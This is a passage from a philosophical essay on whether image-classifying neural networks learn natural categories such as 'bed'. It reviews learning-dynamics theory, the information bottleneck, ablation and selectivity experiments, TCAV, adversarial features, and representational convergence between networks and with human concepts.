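The same calculation works for rooms. Suppose a bedroom, a youth hostel, a kitchen and a bakery all have walls. The bedroom and the hostel have beds, and the kitchen and the bakery have ovens. Each room also has one feature of its own: a dressing table, lockers, a fridge and a shop counter, respectively. Apart from what all four rooms share, the strongest distinction is between rooms with beds and rooms with ovens, with a strength s of √3, or about 1.73. The distinctions between bedroom and hostel and between kitchen and bakery each have a strength of 1. With ε = 0.01, the network learns the bed–oven distinction after about 3.0τ and the finer ones after about 4.6τ, even though no label groups the bedroom with the hostel.

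A network with one layer of weights takes time τ · ln(s/ε) to learn a distinction, which is about 5.2τ for the broad distinction and 4.6τ for the fine ones. It learns them all at roughly the same time, and the broad distinction is no longer learned first. In this theory, the order of learning depends on having a hidden layer.

The theory also predicts some odd mistakes. When the network has learned to separate rooms with beds from rooms with ovens, but not yet the bedroom from the hostel, it predicts a dressing table at half strength for both. The prediction for the hostel fades to zero as the network learns to tell the two apart. Saxe and colleagues show that their network's prediction that a salmon can fly rises and falls in the same way, and compare this with children who believe for a time that worms have bones. A network with a single layer of weights never makes such mistakes.

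Some categories are too weak for the network to learn at all. Suppose that K_o items out of N_o belong to a category and that K_f properties out of N_f are typical of it. An item in the category has each typical property with probability p, and any other combination of item and property occurs with probability q. The coherence of the category is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] · K_o·K_f / √(N_o·N_f)

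and the network learns the category only if C is greater than 1. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a first factor of 1, a category of 40 items with 40 typical properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. With 30 items and 30 properties, the coherence is 0.71 and the category is lost in the noise. Beds should do well by this measure, since they occur in many photographs and come with pillows, sheets and headboards.

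The theory applies to image networks only by analogy. It assumes that the inputs are roughly uncorrelated, which pixels are not, and that the network has no activation function. Saxe and colleagues do point out that their network separates plants from animals, and then birds from fish, in an order that closely resembles the one in an earlier simulation of a network with activation functions. The theory also determines the content of the hidden layer only up to an arbitrary rotation, so it predicts that the layer will separate rooms with beds from rooms with ovens but gives no reason to expect any one unit to do so.

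### Keeping what predicts the label

The information bottleneck is a different theory of what hidden layers learn, which Naftali Tishby and his collaborators applied to deep networks. It treats a layer as a summary T of the picture X. A good summary says as much as possible about the label Y while keeping as little as possible of everything else in the picture. This amounts to minimising

I(X;T) − β · I(T;Y)

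where I is mutual information, a measure in bits of how much one thing tells you about another. The number β sets how much accuracy is worth compared with compression.

Suppose half the photographs show bedrooms and half show kitchens, and every bedroom has a bed but no kitchen does. A summary that records only whether there is a bed keeps 1 bit about the picture and gives 1 bit about the label, so the total is 1 − β. If it also records which of four equally common colours the bed has, it keeps 2 bits about the picture but still gives only 1 bit about the label, so the total is 2 − β. Lower totals are better, so leaving out the colour is better for any value of β. A summary that keeps nothing has a total of 0, so recording the bed is worthwhile if β is greater than 1.

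This explains why a network might group together beds of different colours, but not why it would have a category of beds at all. In the example, a summary that recorded "bedroom or kitchen" directly would score just as well as one that recorded the bed. If a few bedrooms had no bed, the direct summary would predict the label better. The formula leaves out how hard it is to get from pixels to a label, and intermediate steps are useful because of that difficulty.

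Researchers also dispute whether real networks follow the theory. Räz notes that many successful networks have far more weights than they seem to need, so it is unclear why limited space would force them to compress. He mentions the randomness in gradient descent as another possible cause. Compression is also difficult to measure. If a network has no random noise and no two pictures produce exactly the same responses, the responses identify the picture completely, and I(X;T) is as high as it can be. How much compression researchers find then depends on how coarsely they round the responses. In 2018 Andrew Saxe and colleagues reported that networks compressed during training if their activation function levelled off at both ends, but generally not if they used the common function that sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

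Räz finds the theory more convincing as a picture of how categories depend on one another. Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues used it to predict how languages divide up the colours, and the predictions closely matched real colour terms. When a language gains a colour word, the borders between its other colours move too. If networks work the same way, the limits of the bed category would depend on which other categories the network has room for.

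### When training finds a shortcut instead

Suppose all the bedroom photographs came from one estate agent and had a small logo in the corner. In the earlier calculation, a logo unit would grow just as a bed unit does. If the logo unit grew first and already added 0.9 to the score, the initial error left for the bed unit to correct would be 0.09 instead of 0.99, and the bed unit's weights would change eleven times more slowly. The network might label every training picture correctly and learn very little about beds.

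A shortcut is a clue that works in the training pictures but fails elsewhere. Freiesleben cites a network that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He distinguishes four kinds of clue: features that define a class, other clues that people also use, reliable clues that people do not use (such as fine textures), and accidents of the particular collection of pictures. All four lower the error, and he concludes that networks probably use some of each. But a network's features can't all be accidents, because engineers routinely adapt a network trained on one task to another with little new data. This would not work if its features were useless outside the original pictures.

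In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a network generalises, or succeeds on new data, to the extent that it picks up regularities that the training data inherit from the world, and that it develops internal structure as it does so. A network trained on random labels has no regularities to find and can only memorise. They accept that a network may also rely on memorised answers or a collection of faulty rules of thumb. Their philosophical argument does not predict which features a given set of photographs will produce. Success on new photographs is also a weak test if they contain the same logo as the training photographs.

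Usefulness is a limited explanation because it would account for a bed category and a logo category in the same way, as categories that lowered the error. Whether training produces a bed unit depends on how well beds predict the labels in the training photographs, how easily the network can detect them, and what other clues are available.

### What fails when units are switched off

Ablation tests whether the trained network depends on a category, which is a stronger claim than that the category would help with the task. The bed unit that Zhou and colleagues switched off was typical of its layer. For more than half of the units in that layer, switching one off cut accuracy on some kind of place by more than 10%. In one example, switching off a unit that responded to waterfalls cut accuracy on waterfalls by 50%, the largest loss, and also affected fountains and hot springs. Overall accuracy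 never changed by more than 1%, because a unit that affects three of the 365 kinds of place changes the average very little.

The largest of 365 losses will tend to look impressive whatever is removed, so the researchers repeated the test with random mixtures of units, which they obtained by rotating the layer's axes. Removing one of these mixtures caused smaller losses on the worst-affected kind of place than removing a single unit did, so picking the worst case does not fully explain the damage. When the researchers switched off the five units that mattered most to a kind of place, accuracy on it fell by about 28% on average, and when they switched off ten, it fell by more than 40%. Switching off random groups of the same size made almost no difference.

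Bau and colleagues also tested a larger network trained on the same 365 kinds of place. For each kind, they measured how well the network could tell it from all the others, on a test where guessing would give 50%. They used the training pictures to rank the units by importance, then used different pictures to measure how much accuracy fell when units were removed, so that lucky choices would not inflate the result. The four units that mattered most for recognizing ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

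| Units left in the layer | Ski resorts against all other places (chance 50%) | All 365 places (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

Without the 20 units most important for recognising ski resorts, the network could hardly recognise them, though it recognised places in general nearly as well as before. With only those 20, it still recognised ski resorts but almost nothing else. The pattern was the same for the other places, and removing the 20 most important units for a place reduced accuracy on that place to 53.0% on average.

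They also tested the network with altered pictures. An algorithm changed a photograph of a ski resort too slightly for people to notice, but the network labelled it a bedroom. The units for snow, mountains, houses and trees now responded less, and the units for beds, heads and sofas responded more, in places where there were none. Across 1,000 altered pictures, the units whose responses changed most were those most important for the old and new labels. The label therefore depends on the bed units even when they respond to something that isn't a bed.

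These experiments show that trained networks depend on such units, but not that a network needs them to learn the task. A network that never had a bed unit might still learn to recognise bedrooms another way.

### Training against selective units

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this by intervening during training. They measured how selective each unit was for one of the labelled classes, using

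SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is the unit's average response to its favourite class and μ_rest is its average response to all the others. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to everything and 1 for a unit that responds to a single class. They then added the average index over the network to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary error − α · (average SI)

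A negative α penalises selective units and a positive α rewards them.

Without a penalty on selectivity, an 18-layer network trained on small photographs of objects reached 51.57% accuracy. A moderate penalty lowered its average selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. A stronger penalty lowered the index to 0.12, with accuracy not significantly different from the ordinary network's. In a second network, trained on a different set of pictures, selectivity could be reduced by a factor of about 20 with only a 2% loss of accuracy. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy, eventually to about 25% in the first network. The ordinary networks had therefore become more selective than the task required.

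The index measures how selective a unit is for one of the classes that people labelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether networks need categories like "bed". A bed unit in a scene network responds to several of those classes. Suppose there are ten kinds of room. A unit that responds with 1 to bedrooms and 0.1 to everything else has an index of 0.82. A bed unit might respond with 1 to bedrooms, 0.9 to hotel rooms and youth hostels, and 0.1 to the other seven, which gives it an index of 0.57. The penalty is therefore larger for the bedroom unit, and might even favour units that detect parts shared by several classes.

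A network can also have a category for beds without having a single neuron for beds, because the category can be spread over many neurons. The theory of Saxe and colleagues allows for this. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) counts weighted combinations of neurons as units, so by its definition such a network could still have a bed unit.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether the penalty had just moved selectivity into such combinations. They searched each layer for the most selective combinations of units and found that these too became less selective as the penalty grew, so the penalty had mostly removed selectivity rather than moving it. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective combinations stayed about as selective as before. Object detectors in scene networks are most common in late layers like these, so the categories could still survive there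 in a distributed form.

Other changes to training also affect units more than performance. When Zhou and colleagues added batch normalisation, single units became less important for recognising particular places, while overall accuracy stayed about the same. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, had a stronger effect. With half the units in a layer switched off at each step, the network could not rely on any one of them, so information about each place spread across the layer. Far fewer units matched nameable categories, and accuracy fell by 2%. Usefulness to the training goal can explain why a network tracks beds at all, but we have to look at the details of training to explain why one unit does most of the tracking.

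To test directly whether scene networks need a category for beds, researchers would penalise any combination of units that tracks beds, then check whether the network could still learn to recognise bedrooms. Neither ablation nor the selectivity penalty does this. López-Rubio reports that some architectures learn to recognise or generate scenes without developing high-level categories, which suggests that these are one good solution among several.

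### Coactivation and functional role

Freiesleben proposes two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a learned concept. The part must be active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and removing or manipulating the part must take away or change the concept's role in the model's predictions (functional role). He uses "represents" as in "a variable in a physical theory represents mass", and makes no claim about a mind.

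Single units meet the coactivation condition to varying degrees. In the scene network of Bau and colleagues, an aeroplane unit overlapped with the outlines of aeroplanes by only 9%. But when they used it to pick out airliners and warplanes in a separate collection with 1,000 classes of object, its accuracy was 85.6%, with equal weight given to images with and without those aircraft. A unit can therefore be a fairly good sign that an aeroplane is present even if it traces the outline poorly, though this one makes too many mistakes to count as an exact match.

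Freiesleben is not convinced that the experiments on single units show a functional role. He puts the typical loss for the worst-affected class at around 8%, and infers that even removing all 37 of the units that match aeroplanes in one network would probably do little harm. That inference is unsafe because, if the 37 units do the same job, removing one still leaves 36 to do it, but removing all of them could be disastrous. The ski-resort experiment, which he does not discuss, shows that removing a group of units can do far more damage than the effect of removing one would suggest.

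That experiment doesn't quite meet his condition either, because the researchers chose each group for its importance to a scene. The group for ski resorts included units for snow, mountains, houses and trees, so removing it shows what several categories do together. The generator experiments come closer, since the researchers chose 20 units that matched trees, and removing them cut the area of trees in the pictures by 53.3%. For beds in a classifier, the best evidence is still the single unit whose removal made the network worse at recognising bedrooms and youth hostels in particular. We would expect that if the unit's role is to detect beds, but the network still recognised many of these places without it.

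On this evidence, groups of units come much closer to meeting both conditions than single units do. This is compatible with the conclusion of Freiesleben, who thinks that networks may well learn some human concepts and doubts only that they store each one in its own unit.

### Can a useful category be unexpected?

A goal can make something predictable without mentioning it. López-Rubio explains the categories by their usefulness for the training goal, yet calls them "not expected from the optimization of such goals" because the goals do not mention objects. But if someone is ordered to reach an island, anyone who knows that islands are surrounded by water will expect them to use a boat, even if the order does not mention one.

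His two statements are compatible if "unexpected" means that nobody could predict the categories from the goal *alone*. That is true, since training a network to name scenes would not produce bed units if bedrooms had no beds. But it is a weak claim, because the categories can be predicted from the goal and the pictures together. Saxe and colleagues can calculate from the data which distinctions will appear in their simple networks and in what order. For real scene networks, the 2014 study found that the objects with the most units were largely the ones that best identified a place. It is harder to predict which unit will respond to beds, or whether any single unit will.

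Unpredictability is part of what López-Rubio means by "emergent". If he keeps that requirement, each improvement in the theory of learning makes the categories less emergent, even though the networks haven't changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a similar notion when they say that a network's low-level mathematical facts completely determine it, but that some of its properties are not apparent from those facts. Whether a property is apparent also depends on what people can see in the facts.

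In The Brains Blog's *Conceptual Emergence and Neural Networks*, the philosopher Paul Humphreys argues that image networks stop seeming emergent once it is clear how each layer builds on the last. They seem emergent at first because each layer has a new kind of representation that depends on the one before. When researchers translate these representations back into pictures, they find edges in the first layer and combinations of those edges in the next.

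This objection doesn't affect the other part of López-Rubio's definition, that the categories come from the interaction of many simple units. The bed example fits that part, since the unit's response to beds grew only because the output was coming to depend on it. This condition requires more than the absence of a label, because an engineer could have built a bed detector by hand and left it unlabelled. But it amounts to saying that the network learned the category, as Räz does when he calls concepts emergent if they are neither built in nor among the labels.

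In a reply to a reader, Humphreys adds that it may not be surprising if such networks learn categories that people recognise, since people compiled the training pictures and most of the networks are meant to produce answers that people can use. He would find it more interesting if a network trained without labels built up, step by step, representations that had a stable interpretation but did not correspond to anything in human language.

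## Are the categories in the network, or read into it by observers?

López-Rubio calls many natural visual categories universal because networks learn them without being taught, and he concludes that they were already in the photographs. He thinks the category "bed" is not arbitrary, although the word is. He adds that different networks learn the same categories, with small variations, without exchanging information.

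His own Definition 1 seems to count against this, because it makes naturalness depend on usefulness to people. Elsewhere in the article, he uses "naturalness" to mean that humans did not make the categories. The two statements are compatible. Human digestion determines which plants are edible, but the plants grow without us. Similarly, human needs might determine which categories we call natural, but whether a network can find them without being taught would depend on the photographs.

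But the definition makes universality hard to test. Suppose one network has learned ten categories useful to people, and another has learned the same ten plus a thousand that mean nothing to us. Researchers who look for units that match human words will find ten in each. They would also find matches if the names were wrong, or if people had indirectly passed the categories to the network.

### Giving the category a name

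López-Rubio sees a danger of self-deception here. In response, he relies on the fact that the people who named what units respond to could not confer, yet largely agreed with each other and with the outlines that others had drawn. But these people shared everyday categories. Their agreement shows that "bed" is a natural description of the pictures for people like them, but not that the unit responds to whatever makes something a bed.

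Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, turns this worry into two arguments. Both start from the difference between a concept's extension, which is everything it applies to, and its meaning. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes that a cat is an animal and usually has fur. Any set of example pictures is only part of a concept's extension, and many meanings are consistent with the same examples.

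Räz's first argument is about network dissection, which picks the best match from a fixed list of labels. If the right label is not on the list, the best match is still wrong. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen made the same complaint about science, where the best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot. Letting people name the regions freely removes the need for a list, but it doesn't answer Räz's second argument, that a network may respond to "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where we see a plane.

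Räz takes this second argument from W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing the unknown word "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and pointing can't settle which, because wherever there is one there is the other. The shiny tube is easier to settle, because a steel pipe with rungs welded to it is a tube with bars but not a plane, and researchers can show it to the network. In the preprint of his article, Räz used "a tube with wings" instead, which is harder to tell apart from a plane because almost everything that fits the description is a plane.

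Useful pictures for testing the bed unit would include a picnic blanket with cushions and a camp bed with no bedding. Each test can rule out a description of what the unit detects, though no number of tests will rule out every alternative. Human words also have the kind of indeterminacy that no picture could resolve, so it is not a special reason to doubt that networks have categories.

### Testing a concept with examples

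Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) lets researchers choose the category themselves and define it by examples. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, use it to test how much the concept matters to a class that the network can name:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the responses of one layer.
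3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of responses apart. The direction at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector, v.
4. Take a picture x of the class, such as a zebra, and calculate whether a tiny step along v would raise the network's score for "zebra".
5. Repeat this for all the zebra pictures. The TCAV score is the share of them for which the "zebra" score would rise.
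6. Train the vector again with other random pictures, typically 500 times. Keep the result only if the TCAV scores differ significantly from 0.5.

The calculation in step 4 is

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

where f(x) stands for the layer's responses to the picture, h is the score for the class, and ∇h lists how fast that score changes with each response. Suppose a layer has two units and the vector for "bed" is (0.8, 0.6). For one bedroom photograph, the "bedroom" score rises by 2 for each unit of the first response and falls by 1 for each unit of the second. Then S is 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1, and the photograph counts in favour. For another photograph the rates are 0.5 and −1, so S is −0.2 and it counts against. If 90 out of 100 bedrooms count in favour, the TCAV score is 0.9. Only the sign of S matters, so a picture in which beds make hardly any difference counts as much as one in which they decide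 the answer.

Step 6 is necessary because any two sets of pictures will produce some vector, even if both are random. The test weeds out vectors that have no consistent effect on the class, but it does not show that a vector stands for the concept the researchers had in mind. Kim and colleagues trained a vector on pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes. The top three were all pinstripes, probably because executives wear suits, although nobody had intended the vector to include suits.

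Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied this problem with artificial pictures of coloured, textured shapes, so that they could control which features occurred together. In one set, any shape could be any colour. In a second, only triangles were red, and in a third, red and triangles always occurred together. They trained a network on each set and compared its vectors for "red" and "triangle". The vectors had no positive association in the first network, had a small one in the second, and were nearly identical in the third.

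In the second network, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the label depended only on stripes and triangles. The network correctly classified all 2,374 striped triangles in the test pictures. Nicolson and colleagues infer that it probably did not use colour and that the high score is misleading. But if red shapes were always triangles in the test pictures too, a network could treat red as extra evidence for a triangle without ever making a mistake. Testing the network on red striped squares would settle whether it does. Similarly, a vector trained on ordinary photographs of beds would probably also be a vector for pillows.

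The answer can also depend on the layer. In a network trained on the artificial shapes, crosses counted in favour of the class "solid red squares" in one layer and against it in the next, although a classifier could pick out crosses from either layer with more than 93% accuracy. To see how common such disagreement is, Nicolson and colleagues gave each pair of concept and class a consistency score, which is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 if they are evenly split. If three layers out of four agree, the score is 0.5. The average was 0.84 for the artificial shapes and 0.87 for a network trained on photographs, but 23% of the pairs for the shapes and 14% for the photographs scored 0.5 or less.

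A vector's effect can also depend on position. In a network that had to recognise striped triangles on the left of the picture, a vector for stripes on the left had a clear positive effect, while one for stripes on the right often had no significant effect. Convolutional filters are applied in the same way at every position, but later layers can still process a filter's response differently depending on where it occurs.

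### Combining imperfect methods

Räz accepts that every method for identifying concepts has faults of this kind. He proposes combining several methods with different faults, a strategy that biologists developed for checking simplified models of populations. If TCAV and feature visualisation both identify beds, that is better evidence than either result alone. Feature visualisation needs no example photographs. It starts from a random picture and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to make a unit respond more strongly, and then a person decides what the resulting picture shows.

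How much this helps depends on how independent the methods are. Räz considers feature visualisation and TCAV independent because only the first relies on optimising a picture. However, a person has to supply the examples for TCAV and interpret the picture in feature visualisation. Someone who never thinks of shiny tubes will not collect pictures of them for TCAV and may not recognise them in a visualisation. Freiesleben also points out that small changes to the setup of feature visualisation can change what appears. For one unit, the results included cat heads, car fronts and bee bodies.

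Räz also suggests using artificial pictures whose contents are known, which is a better check because it can separate things that normally occur together. Experimenters could generate pictures of rooms with pillows but no beds, and of rooms with beds but no pillows, then see which ones the unit responds to. If it responded to the pillows, we would have to rename the category, but the network would still have learned it without a label.

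### What people put into the photographs

A room label can provide much of the information about whether a photograph contains a bed. Suppose half the photographs show bedrooms and half show kitchens, and that 95% of the bedrooms and 2% of the kitchens contain a bed. Whether a photograph contains a bed is then almost exactly one bit of information, and the room label supplies 0.79 bits. The label still doesn't indicate where the bed is, what it looks like, or that the bed matters rather than the curtains. López-Rubio is right that the network has to work this out, but the label helps a good deal.

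Self-supervised training, which produced DINOv2, gives the network no labels, but people still decide which pictures it sees. In *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) assembled the network's 142 million training pictures by searching a much larger collection from the web for ones that resembled pictures in existing datasets. One of those datasets was ImageNet, which people had organised by kind of object, so human labels still influenced which pictures the network learned from.

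Photographers also tend to put the thing that interests them in the middle, the right way up and in full view, which makes it easier to separate from its surroundings. The training method builds in a further assumption, that cropping and recolouring do not change what a picture shows. DINOv2 learns partly by giving similar outputs for different crops of the same picture, including crops with altered colours. This helps the network recognise objects, though it favours no particular kind of object.

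Beds look alike because people make them for the same purpose, so even a camera that took pictures at random would record a category shaped by human needs. Trees, however, would look alike even if there were no people. Both examples support López-Rubio's claim equally well if he means that a network can learn a category without anyone pointing it out, but trees are a much better example if he means that the category does not depend on people at all.

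### Patterns that people do not use

Besides categories that look human, networks rely on patterns that no human would pick out. Freiesleben takes adversarial images as evidence that networks do not use exactly the concepts that humans use. For example, a scene network labelled a picture of a ski resort a bedroom after it was altered in ways people cannot see.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether the invisible changes are meaningless noise. They took small photographs from ten classes and chose a new class at random for each photograph. They altered each one slightly until an existing network put it in the new class, then gave it that class as its label. To a person, most of the labels looked wrong, such as a dog labelled as a ship. A second network, trained only on these pictures, correctly classified 63% of unaltered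 photographs, where guessing would give 10%.

The visible contents of the training pictures were unrelated to their labels, so the second network must have learned from the invisible patterns. Those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs, or they would not have helped the network classify them. A network that uses these patterns has found a real regularity, though not one that people use.

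If the alteration to the ski resort image added a pattern that tends to accompany real beds, the bed units may have been responding to that pattern all along, together with the visible shape of a bed. Their category would then overlap with the human category of beds without being the same, and their response to the altered image might not be an error.

Standard CNNs also differ from people in how much they rely on texture, which people can see. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased towards Texture*, made pictures with the shape of one thing and the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape 96% of the time. A standard CNN chose it 22% of the time. The same kind of network chose the shape 81% of the time after training on photographs that the researchers had repainted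 in random artistic styles, which made texture unreliable.

Larger networks have since come closer to people on this test. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported a network that chose the shape 87% of the time. A preference for texture is therefore not a general feature of the networks of 2025 and 2026. Adversarial images have been harder to overcome. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a network that correctly classified 74% of altered photographs from ten classes, a record at the time. Good networks classify almost all of the unaltered photographs correctly.

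Networks may still have human categories. Freiesleben thinks they probably learn both human categories and ones people do not use, and he speculates that the useful patterns people do not use far outnumber the ones they do. The usual methods cannot test this. TCAV, for instance, needs examples of the concept, and nobody can collect examples of a pattern they have never noticed. So counting the human categories in a network gives us little idea of what share of its categories they make up.

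### Do different networks find the same things?

If the categories are universal in a strong sense, networks with different training pictures, architectures and goals should learn the same ones. Researchers can test this by comparing networks directly instead of looking for matches with human words.

In *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, Li and Zhang (2023) look for effects on a network's answer that appear only when certain inputs occur together. For two parts of a picture, the combined effect is the score with both parts visible, minus the score with each one alone, plus the score with neither. If the "bedroom" score is 5 with a bed and a pillow visible, 3 with only the bed, 1 with only the pillow and 0 with neither, the combined effect is 5 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 1. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of alternating signs.

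Any network's score can be written as the sum of such effects, so the fact that they add up doesn't show that the network has learned concepts. Li and Zhang therefore set further conditions. Only a few combinations should matter for any one input, and the same ones should recur across inputs and consistently favour the same class. Different networks trained for the same task should also have similar sets of combinations. For a typical input, about 20 to 80 combinations had a considerable effect. Li and Zhang report that well-trained networks usually meet the conditions, although some extreme cases do not. This supports the idea that networks share reusable patterns, but the evidence comes from fairly simple tasks, such as detecting glasses in portraits. For three-dimensional shapes, the inputs were parts that people had already marked, such as the wheels and seat of a motorbike, so the method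 could only find combinations of human categories.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) make the much bolder claim that networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become larger and more capable, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. They suggest that the networks are all approaching the same statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

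Huh and colleagues compare a vision network with a language network by giving one a set of photographs and the other their captions. For each photograph, they list the others that the vision network represents most similarly, its nearest neighbours, and do the same for its caption in the language network. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. With 1,000 photographs and lists of ten, two unrelated networks would score about 0.01 by chance, and a score of 0.2 would mean that the lists had two photographs in common on average. More capable language networks scored higher against vision networks, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

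*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) points out that the size of the collection affects this measure. If only two bedrooms appear among a thousand unrelated scenes, almost any two networks will make them neighbours, because no other scene is as similar. With a thousand bedrooms, a vision network might group those with the same colour of bedspread, while a language network groups those whose captions mention a hotel. Agreement in a sparse collection may show only that both networks can tell bedrooms from mountains. The study also found that the reported trend levels off with more recent language models, and that richer captions do not close the remaining gap between vision and language.

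*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) is more favourable to the hypothesis, finding that alignment still rises with the ability of newer language models if the captions are clean and informative. But it found much less alignment between vision and language than between networks that learn from the same kind of data, and it warns that differences in network depth and width can distort the scores. The two studies disagree more about whether alignment rises with ability than about the gap between vision and language, which matters more here. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) argues that the gap will not disappear with scale because it comes from the data. It found that no linear transformation can align existing vision and language representations, and that systems with less well aligned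 components fail more often at tasks people find simple.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also have not agreed on what the networks are supposed to be converging on. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), earlier comparisons between local and overall similarity changed two things at once: the scale, and whether researchers compared relations between items or the geometry of the whole space.

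Even perfect convergence would leave López-Rubio with a problem, because people take the photographs and write the captions, mostly about things that matter to them. Two networks could agree because each has learned about the world, or because each has learned what people like to photograph and describe. Comparing more networks trained on the same kind of material cannot separate these explanations. It would help to compare networks trained on recordings that nobody had framed or selected, made in places that people had not built.

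Similar neighbours also do not guarantee similar categories. Two networks can place the same two bedroom images close together, one because the images both show beds and the other because they both have soft lighting, and the alignment score would be the same as if both networks had relied on the beds.

### Do networks agree with people?

López-Rubio thinks that a match between the visual categories of networks and people would be informative whether or not networks are good models of the brain. If they are, brains may also find visual categories independently of culture. If not, two quite different kinds of system have found the same categories, which makes it more likely that others could too. The second case would be better evidence that the categories are universal, as long as the match does not come from what people put into the training.

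*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023) gives two reasons to expect only a partial match between a network's categories and human concepts. People share concepts partly because they need to communicate, but ordinary training doesn't require an image network to communicate. People also have many tasks, whereas a network with one simple task can often rely on a shortcut. Neither reason is conclusive, because people and networks could still find the same categories if those were the easiest to find. The colour borders in the object-recognition network show that some agreement is possible without communication.

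One way to measure agreement is to show people or a model three objects and ask which is the odd one out. Choosing the lorry from a cat, a dog and a lorry implies that the cat and the dog are the most similar pair. Nobody has to name a category, which avoids some of the problems with labels. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, collected 4.7 million such choices from language models, some of which could also process pictures. The choices covered 1,854 objects, which can form about a billion sets of three. The researchers used this sample to calculate 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices. Many were easy to interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgements.

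That agreement is impressive, but it is weak evidence for categories that nobody taught, because these models had learned from vast amounts of text in which people describe cats as animals and lorries as vehicles. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) avoids part of this problem by comparing separate vision and language networks. It reports that the structure they share reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. This finding is partly based on a collection in which people had chosen between pictures for the same description. The vision networks had not necessarily learned from text, but the pictures still came from people.

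People organise objects at several levels, so that a poodle is a dog, a dog is an animal and an animal is a living thing. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* that vision networks did not capture all these levels accurately. For networks that learn from labels, part of the reason may be that training usually penalises mistaking a dog for a cat as much as mistaking it for a lorry, so it does little to make the network group the animals together.

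To correct this, the researchers trained a teacher network to imitate human judgements of similarity and used it to adjust several existing vision networks. The adjusted networks agreed better with people, including on new judgements that covered several levels. They needed human information to do this, which counts against the idea that networks find the human system of categories untaught. But they also did better at a range of other visual tasks and coped better with unfamiliar kinds of pictures. The human way of grouping things therefore seems to reflect something useful about the world as well as human habit, even though the networks had not found all of it by themselves.

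## What is a subjective category representation?

Buckner calls one system's own representation of a category a "subjective category representation". He introduced the term in 2018 mainly by contrast with Fregean concepts, which require "intersubjective agreement and objective standards of correctness". A network could have a category for beds even if no person or other network set the same boundaries for it.

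An argument about a futon illustrates these requirements. Anna thinks it is a bed and Ben thinks it isn't. They disagree only if both are thinking of the same category, and the argument has a point only if one of them can be wrong. If "bed" meant whatever looks like a bed to the speaker, both could be right. Buckner's modest notion covers both Anna's and Ben's ways of sorting things, but it doesn't require the two to match or either to be correct.

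### Where the terms come from

Buckner cites Edouard Machery's *Doing without Concepts* (2009) for the demanding notion and Christopher Gauker's *Words and Images* (2011) for the modest one. He also borrows the word "conceptualizations" from Gauker. Machery and Gauker disagree about the word "concept". Machery explains in his review of *Words and Images* that his own book argued that psychologists and philosophers use the word for different things, while Gauker thinks it always means the constituents of judgements. If Machery is right, a psychologist who credits pigeons with a concept of a tree and a philosopher who denies it may not be contradicting each other. Buckner could then also study what the psychologist has in mind without taking a position on the rest.

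Gauker is a surprising source for a notion of categories learned from pictures, because he denies that anyone can get concepts that way. In *Three Kinds of Nonconceptual Seeing-as*, Gauker (2017) defines concepts as the building blocks of the thoughts that sentences express. The concept of a mammal, for example, is part of the thought that some mammals lay eggs. This definition leaves open whether creatures without language have concepts, but the theory in his book implies that they don't. In Machery's summary, Gauker identifies concepts with words and judgements with assertions in inner speech.

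One of Gauker's arguments concerns a brown wooden Windsor armchair. If seeing the chair involved a general concept, we should be able to say which one. But "chair", "Windsor chair" and "wooden piece of furniture" all fit, and Gauker finds nothing in the perception to decide between them. He describes these as different levels of conceptualization and concludes that perception has no particular level. He also rejects the idea that perception contains only completely specific concepts, such as one exact shape, because two half slabs in the right positions can look just like one whole slab.

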